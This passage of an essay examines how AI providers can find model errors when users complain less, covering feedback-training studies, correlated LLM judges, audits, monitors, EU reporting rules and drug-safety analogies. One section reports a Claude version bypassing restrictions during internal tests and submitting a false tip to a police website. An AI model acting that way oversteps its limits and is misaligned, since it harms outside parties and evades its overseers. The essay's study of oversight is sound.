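Training with the complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before any training. Results with LMSYS data were similar, except that the complaints had no effect on Mistral's MT-Bench results. Liu's team suggests that learning to guess what people left unsaid may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which can be done without user complaints.

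Other training methods have had more success with the same kind of data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely a model was to write each word of an answer before and after it read the user's next message. The model was then trained to use the words that had become less likely less often. If the next message had nothing to do with the answer, the likelihoods hardly changed, so a mislabelled new request did little harm.

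Qwen3-8B improved on all five scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. A program can check the answers on two of the tests, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gains on those two. When the conversations were chosen at random, most of the gains were smaller, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6 points. A smaller model also did worse on those prompts.

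The experiment had no group that trained on fresh answers without the users' messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included one, comparing a model trained on rewrites based on users' comments with a model trained on rewrites from scratch. When a judge took account of what each user had wanted in earlier conversations, the model trained on users' comments beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the other model. On two general tests, the models scored nearly the same (35.2 against 34.7, and 51.2 against 50.0). The model seems to have learned from the comments what those users wanted, but little that would help everyone.

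Jin's team also found that most of the improvement disappeared unless they filtered the data. Their filter included a reward model that discarded any rewrite it scored below the original. It would therefore also discard a good correction that it wrongly scored lower, which is the failure Don-Yehiya's team looked for.

### Planted errors

To get answers with known errors, Don-Yehiya's team first took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to make four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one planted error. One version swapped cause and effect, another replaced a name or number, another reversed a piece of logic, and another left out something essential. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.

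Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a user typing on a phone. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. Both conditions started from the same faulty answers, which removes the flaw in Liu's comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

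The team repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat collections. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only version that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
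| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead of 42.7% and 77.9%. The benefit is large either way.)

The complaint cut Gemini 3 Flash's failures on planted errors from 13.7% to 4.4%. Even a vague complaint such as "wrong" or "nope" raised Gemini's success rate by about 3 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by about 10. A bare thumbs-down carries about as much information as one of these complaints, so it can help a model find an error even though it doesn't show where the error is.

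The 86.3% is the best evidence that a company could manage without users' corrections, but it probably overstates how well a judge would find errors in real use. Every answer in the experiment was wrong, and the model only had to revise it. A company has to find the wrong answers among a much larger number of correct ones, and if a model rewrites everything it receives, its revisions don't show which answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors itself, so they may have been of a kind it recognises easily.

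When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It was less reliable when both answers had been revised. Models revising without a complaint made more changes to tone and layout, and the judge apparently gave these too much weight. Among the 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with help, the judge preferred the still-wrong answer in 39% of cases and called a tie in 6%.

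### Real complaints

The real complaints matter more because nobody planted the errors, but they are harder to interpret. The test counts a revision as successful if it does what the user asked for in her complaint, and only one of the two models had read that request. If a user asks for a summary and then says it should have covered only the second chapter, a model that never saw the second message can satisfy her only by luck. So the difference between 70% and 89% partly reflects that one model had seen the instruction and the other hadn't.

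The judge, too, had only the conversation up to the original request, and had to choose the better answer to that request. A careful human expert might also have preferred the full summary, so the 34% is weak evidence that the judge reasons badly.

This still matters for oversight because if users stop complaining, a company's judge will have to work without that information, as this one did. If what a user wants can't be inferred from her request, then however well the judge reasons, it will miss that the answer failed to provide it.

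A second difficulty is whether the grading of the real cases was right. People checked a sample of the grades, and the team reports their agreement with the AI grader as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and an AI each say "fixed" in 60% of cases, which is about the average of the four rates for real complaints. They would agree 52% of the time by chance, with both saying "fixed" in 36% of cases and "not fixed" in 16%. The kappa of 0.81 for planted errors would then mean about 91% agreement. The kappa of 0.24 for real complaints would mean about 64%, only 12 points better than chance. The kappa for real complaints is also based on just 63 cases, so the true value could easily be anywhere between 0 and about 0.5.

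Random grading errors would usually make the benefit of feedback look smaller, so they can't easily explain gains of 19 and 27 points. Bias could explain them, though, because the grader also read the complaint and may have given credit to revisions that merely echoed its wording.

Poor grading especially weakens the 34.0% figure, which is how often the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision with feedback in the 215 real cases where only that revision had supposedly fixed the problem. This is nearly the same as the 32.5% across all the real cases. On planted errors, where the grading was reliable, limiting the comparison to such cases doubled the figure from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge couldn't recognize fixes in real cases at all, or many of the 215 revisions didn't fix the problem. The published numbers are not enough to determine which.

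The team used Gemini 3 Flash to discard complaints that wouldn't help other people who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. The team told it to keep complaints about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing essential information, and to reject those about taste or personal circumstances, such as one from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. A person who checked 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

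Filtering out corrections that depend on personal circumstances is sensible if the aim is to train a model for everyone. But users' knowledge of their own circumstances is their greatest advantage over an automated judge. The filter therefore removed much of what only users could contribute and kept the kind of error that a good enough checker could find without them. If the judge did miss most of the remaining corrections, that would suggest a weakness that better judges might overcome.

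### A second judge with the same blind spots

Don-Yehiya's team suspected that judges fail on the same problems that models can't fix unaided. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without a complaint, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed one. Some errors may be hard for anyone, so this doesn't prove that judging and fixing fail for the same reason. Even so, a company's judge would be less reliable on the errors that its model needs users to point out.

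Using a stronger model as the judge helps. Qwen3-8B chose the right revision in 67.6% of its own hard cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 81%. But a company can't always find a stronger model to judge its best one.

Using several automated judges helps less than using the same number of independent ones, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on errors. When one of these models served as judge, it passed wrong answers that matched its own, which made weaker models look more accurate than they were.

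*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with much newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the second is also wrong in 8% of the cases the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it is also wrong in about 60% of them (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92).

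The number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, that gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied without making it better. A panel of eleven that mixed strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong ones.

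Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Using a different type of model as a judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that chatbots used as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model of another type. Some of these shared errors may just be disagreements with debatable human labels.

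The risk is most worrying in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may rate another GPT model's clinical text highly because neither model can detect the mistake in it.

Users miss errors for different reasons than automated judges do. They can be misled without sharing a model's training, because they get tired, don't know the subject or don't look. But a user may also have evidence that the model lacks, such as a parent who reads the label on a medicine bottle. Suppose a system gives 10,000 wrong answers and a first judge misses 2,000. A second judge that repeats 60% of those misses leaves 1,200. If users object to 1% of these, the company gets 12 complaints. These are very few, but they concern errors that both judges missed, and some may point to a fault that also caused hundreds of the others. The company could identify them by comparing users' complaints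 with its judges' verdicts. If users became half as likely to object, it would get six.

### What only a user can know

Automated judges can catch some errors without users' help. A judge that can search the web can look up the year Bob Marley's home became a museum or the right dose of a painkiller. A judge with access to historical sources would be better than the student at spotting the invented letter from a medieval commander. Losing users' corrections of such errors does little harm if the company runs the check and the judge gets it right.

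Users can also notice errors that anyone could have found but nobody had looked for. Anthropic could have tested for the idle-session bug in Claude Code, but users ran into it because they leave sessions idle all the time. According to the explanation that Willison quotes, the company's tests missed the infrastructure bugs of 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result would miss those mistakes, but a person watching the work might notice them.

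Users also know what they meant by their requests, facts about their lives that they never typed, and, later, what happened when they followed the advice. A more capable judge doesn't automatically gain this knowledge. Don-Yehiya's results fit that idea. On planted errors, feedback added 35 percentage points for the small model but only 9 for the large one. On real complaints, the benefit fell much less, from 27 points to 19. The grading of the real cases was weak, so this evidence is only suggestive.

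More trust puts some of this knowledge at greater risk than the rest. The cook who wanted a vegan recipe will see the cheese in the list of ingredients however much she trusts the chatbot, and the baker will taste the salt. But users can miss such errors if an agent acts for them and they don't check the result. Someone who tells an agent to order dinner for a vegan guest may not see the cheese until dinner is served.

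When users check AI answers less, they are most likely to miss errors about facts they have to look up. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord that she is moving out, and the letter gives one month's notice. That is the usual period where she lives, so an automated judge that checks the letter against the law will pass it. But her lease, which she hasn't shown the chatbot, requires two months. If she distrusts the letter enough to check the lease, she'll see the mistake and probably type a correction. Otherwise she'll send the letter and the landlord will complain to her, so the chat may never record the mistake.

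## Audits, monitors and outside reports

The tenant's letter gives one month's notice, but her lease requires two. The argument's fourth premise, that no other channel finds the errors users stop reporting, probably holds for her letter, because the lease is in a drawer in her flat. But many other errors leave evidence that a company, a journalist or a regulator could look up.

### Checking a random sample

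In an *audit*, people or tools check a random sample of answers without relying on user complaints. Suppose a provider draws 1,000 answers from a month's logs, and its staff check them and find 90 wrong. The estimated error rate e is 9%. With a sample of n answers, the standard error is the square root of e(1 − e)/n, which is 0.9 percentage points here, so the true rate is probably between 7.2% and 10.8%.

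An audit's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many answers the system gives. A provider with a billion answers a day therefore needs no more checks than one with a million. Checking 1,000 answers at ten minutes each takes about 170 hours of work, which any large company can afford.

An audit would show why the provider's monthly reports fell from 1,000 to 500. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 errors if the error rate had halved, but still about 100 if users had instead become half as attentive. Users' trust doesn't affect the result because the audit doesn't rely on their reports.

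Audits are much worse at finding rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 answers, staff would have to check about 300,000 answers. In the earlier example of a system with a billion answers a day, users objected to only 0.1% of the answers with such a fault, but still sent ten reports a day because together they see every answer, even though they check carelessly. Audits can therefore replace user reports more easily for measuring the overall error rate than for finding rare faults.

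A provider can improve its chances of catching dangerous mistakes by sampling more answers on high-risk topics, but it has to know beforehand which topics those are. If one answer in 1,000 concerns a child's medicine, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such answer, so the provider could draw another 500 from that topic alone.

The staff also need to know the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found correct labels are often late, costly or missing once a system is in use. Anyone can check a museum's opening date in a few minutes, but if a user asks whether her restaurant will survive, the right answer may not be known for two years.

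Checkers make mistakes too. Let s be the share of wrong answers that they recognise and g the share of correct answers that they mistakenly mark as wrong. Then:

measured error rate = e × s + (1 − e) × g

Suppose s is 80% and g is 2%. If the true error rate is 9%, the audit gives 9.0%, because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. If the provider then cuts the true rate to 3%, the audit gives 4.3%. The provider has removed two thirds of its errors but thinks it has removed about half. It can correct for this by solving the equation for e:

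e = (measured error rate − g) / (s − g)

To use this, it has to find out how good its checkers are.

### Planted errors

A provider can test its reviewers by planting errors, as Beck's team did with its participants. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose a provider hides 50 faulty answers among 1,000 real ones, and its reviewers flag 30 of the 50. Their noticing rate d is 60%. If they also flag 54 genuine errors, the real answers probably contain about 90 (54 ÷ 0.6), of which the reviewers missed 36. Because the provider planted only 50 errors, the noticing rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, which would put the number of genuine errors anywhere from 73 to 116.

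The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Beck's participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors about definitions. With similar reviewers, a provider would estimate 66 genuine errors if it planted only wrong digits, and 174 if it planted only errors about definitions. Wrong digits are much easier to plant, so the provider is likely to underestimate the number of genuine errors. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

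A provider shouldn't plant errors in its answers to the public, but it could contact the users who received the 90 wrong answers in its audit, give them the right answers and ask whether they had noticed the errors. It could then measure how often users notice errors separately from how often they report them, as the experiment with clarifying questions did.

### Two incomplete lists

A provider can also estimate how many errors it has missed by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

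Suppose users flag 100 errors in a month's answers. An independent check of the same answers flags 200, and 10 errors are on both lists. The check found 10 of the users' 100 errors, or 10%. If it also found 10% of all errors, its 200 must be a tenth of the total:

total errors = (100 × 200) / 10 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 290 different errors, so about 1,710 are on neither. Users flagged 10 of the 200 errors that the check found, so the overlap also gives an objection rate of 5%.

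An overlap of 10 is so small that chance could easily have made it 6 or 15, which would have changed the estimate to about 3,300 or 1,300. The provider also has to verify the complaints before counting them. If only 50 of the users' 100 reports identified real errors, the estimate falls to 1,000.

If users became half as likely to object to every kind of error, they would flag 50 errors, and about 5 of those would also be on the other list. The estimate would still be 2,000, though less precise. A provider that compared the lists could therefore tell that its users had become less attentive.

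The method assumes that an error's chance of being on one list has nothing to do with its chance of being on the other. That is rarely true, because an error that looks right is hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 9,000 errors:

| | Errors | Users flag | The check flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 10 |
| Hard to spot | 8,000 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 9,000 | 100 | 200 | 10 |

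The last column is rounded to whole errors. The provider sees only the bottom row without its first number, so it again estimates 2,000 errors and misses more than three quarters of the total. It could not detect this from its data. If there were also a million errors that neither users nor the check could detect, the estimate would still be 2,000.

An automated judge is convenient for the second list, but it may miss the same kinds of errors that the model does. Convincing errors will also fool many users, so both lists may omit them, which would make the estimate too low. A specialist with reference books would be a better choice. But if users mostly report errors that only they can recognize, such as one about a clause in their lease, while the specialist finds wrong dates, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

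### Software that watches every conversation

Audits cover a sample, while automated monitors can cover every conversation. Some monitors are filters that check requests and answers for forbidden content, such as instructions for a weapon. Others, such as Anthropic's Clio, summarise large numbers of conversations and group them by subject, so that staff can see patterns without reading what each person wrote. Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't determine what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other systems, and that it omits detail to protect privacy.

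Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Research cited by Rao's team found early promise in this approach, but companies might have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep the reasoning readable. Other monitors use the activity inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that translating this activity into text is proving workable and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs on its products. His team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

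That kind of monitor might catch the letter from the medieval commander, if the model's internal activity is different when it invents a source than when it remembers one. It would be less likely to catch the museum date, because the model's activity may look the same when it copies 1987 from a cited page as when it copies a correct date.

A monitor doesn't depend on user feedback, but someone has to decide what it should look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before users complained about GPT-4o. Monitors mostly look for dangerous requests and misbehaving agents, so a provider could have excellent monitors and still learn little about its models' ordinary factual errors.

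False alarms also limit what monitors can do. Suppose, using invented rates, that a monitor catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. If the fault from the earlier example produces 10,000 bad answers among a billion each day, the monitor flags 9,000 of them along with about a million good ones. More than 99% of its alarms are false, and no company has enough staff to read them all.

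The alarms are still useful if people audit a sample of them. Staff who checked 1,000 flagged answers would find about nine with the fault, while they would most likely find none in 1,000 answers drawn from the whole system. A monitor this good could replace much of what users no longer report about a known rare fault.

Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose watching for patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation, such as a sudden rise in output or the same structure reappearing in unrelated contexts. People would then decide what the patterns mean. The paper reports no measurements, but its approach could apply to a case such as an invented historical letter that turns up in a hundred students' essays. Software could detect the repetition, but a historian would have to recognise that no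 such letter exists, since a famous genuine letter would also appear in a hundred essays.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 a version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

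Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had acted on real websites during Anthropic's internal tests and work, usually by bypassing a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

More sceptical users would not have helped, because no customer was there to notice anything odd. The recipients had the best chance of noticing, but they had little reason to connect a piece of spam with an AI company. Marking it as spam saved detectives from wasting time on it but did not alert Anthropic. Similarly, the pharmacist who corrects a parent's dose without reporting the mistake fixes the immediate problem but does not alert the AI's developer.

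A random audit would probably have missed the tip as well. A company that checks 1,000 of its 200,000 recorded runs has a 1 in 200 chance of picking any particular run. But software can list every time an agent submitted a form to an outside website, and staff could then read that much shorter list. Finding these submissions is easier than finding false statements, because a program can recognise a submitted form without knowing whether its contents are true.

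Agents that work without anyone watching will produce more cases like this one. For these agents, the fourth premise matters more than the first three, because there may be no user signal to lose.

### When outsiders do the checking

Outsiders usually can't draw a random sample of real conversations, so they ask AI assistants their own questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news. The journalists worked in 18 countries and 14 languages and assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

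The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 20% is more than twice the error rate Oumi found for Google's overviews, but the two figures measure different things. News changes quickly, so a model may give an outdated answer, and a journalist can mark down an answer for misleading emphasis that a test with fixed answers wouldn't detect. The broadcasters who judged the answers also compete with AI assistants for their audience. Their expertise is still hard to replace, since readers often ask an assistant about the news because they haven't followed it.

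It's unclear how much the providers did in response to broadcasters' criticism. The BBC's results were somewhat better than in a smaller test it ran in December 2024, though errors were still common. Providers had released new models between the tests, and the results might have improved without the criticism.

A press investigation of health summaries had a clearer effect. In *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice* (January 2026), the Guardian's Andrew Gregory reported that one AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice and could make patients less likely to survive. Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without the context needed to interpret them, so someone with serious liver disease might think they were healthy.

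Nine days later, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. Slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced an overview. Google also kept other summaries the newspaper had criticised, and it defended their sources. The investigation therefore led to a quick correction, but at first only for two exact wordings.

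Patients were unlikely to catch these errors, because a normal range looks authoritative and most people have nothing to compare it with. The Guardian relied on charities and doctors who could recognise them. The case is good evidence against the fourth premise when the advice is dangerous and concerns a well-known disease, because specialists are watching and a newspaper is interested. A tenant who is given the wrong notice period has no specialists or journalists checking the answer.

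News outlets also favour dramatic incidents. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Incident databases use different criteria, and people may not know whether to report a model's behaviour in the same place as a security flaw. Some harms are spread too thinly to make the news. If a chatbot wastes twenty minutes for each of 10,000 people, the total is more than 3,000 hours, but nobody has an incident to report.

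### Legal duties in December 2026

Only one of the two sets of duties to report serious incidents in the European Union's AI Act has practical force so far. That set, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

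Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists eleven ways to monitor a model after release, starting with user feedback. Others include anonymous reporting channels, payments for finding faults and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories also agree to check police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases for serious incidents, and to give independent evaluators free access to their models. They therefore still have many other sources of information if users send less feedback.

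The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets these deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

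The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a parent gives a child a double dose on a chatbot's advice and the doctor never hears about the chatbot, that period never starts. The duty to report is therefore only as effective as the company's means of finding out. A wrong museum date would never have to be reported, and a false tip that goes into a spam folder probably wouldn't either.

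The other set covers *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 72 requires their providers to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Articles 72 and 73 depend on that classification, so they probably have no practical effect until those dates.

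Older systems may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. It adds that systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft doesn't cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, the only one of the two that applies now. The amended law gives the Commission until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

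The July changes strengthened enforcement in one respect by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The office can act on a complaint, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to explain its system and keep its data. Outsiders can therefore report evidence of a fault to the office, but it can only enforce duties in the Act, which doesn't require a search summary to be correct.

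In a March 2026 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the difficulties of monitoring AI systems but set no requirements. Rao and colleagues, who wrote the report, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and effects on society.

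Interaction with people took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, which the report suggests may be a sign of neglect. One participant said that users are likely to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or to answer only when unhappy. Others said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers may not pay for monitoring. Participants also asked for trusted standards, which don't yet exist. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary.

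### How drug safety works with few reports

Drug regulators have never been able to count on people to report most side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Regulators still find dangerous drugs, partly because they don't treat the number of reports as a measure of harm.

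One method compares proportions. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, and 10 of them (5%) mention liver failure. If liver failure appears in 1% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5, and the drug deserves a closer look. If doctors had reported half as many of the new drug's side effects, the regulator would have about 5 reports of liver failure out of 100, and the ratio would be the same. The regulator can use this method without knowing how many people took the drug or what share of side effects went unreported.

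An AI company could do the same with complaints. Suppose they fall from 1,000 a month to 500 after an update, while complaints about medicine doses rise from 10 to 25. The share about doses has risen from 1% to 5%, which the falling total hides. Comparing shares would work even if users had become less critical, as long as their trust had grown about equally on every subject. If their trust had grown most on medicine, complaints about doses would fall fastest and the share would hide the problem too.

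Regulators also use reports to decide what to investigate. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors suspend use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, when about 1.5 million doses had been given. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), the agency calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose, so the reports alone didn't show that the vaccine was causing it. But the agency knew that many cases go unreported, and early results from other studies also suggested a risk.

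The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, later compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with healthy infants. They estimated that the risk was about 22 times as high between three and fourteen days after the first dose.

The method works less well when the harm is already common. Doctors had little reason to suspect the painkiller rofecoxib when an older patient had a heart attack. The most persuasive evidence came from a trial that randomly assigned people to the drug or a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported heart attacks, strokes or similar events in 46 people who took the drug and 26 who took the placebo. By then, millions of people had taken rofecoxib.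 Bad advice that makes a common problem slightly more common, such as recommending a useless cream for a rash, would be just as hard to detect from complaints.

AI companies have an advantage over drug regulators because they can keep a record of every answer. If a parent reports that an AI recommended twice the correct painkiller dose for a child, the company can search its logs for the same mistake, correct it and warn the other parents who received it. But the logs don't show which children took the double dose, and the company may not think to search until someone reports the mistake.
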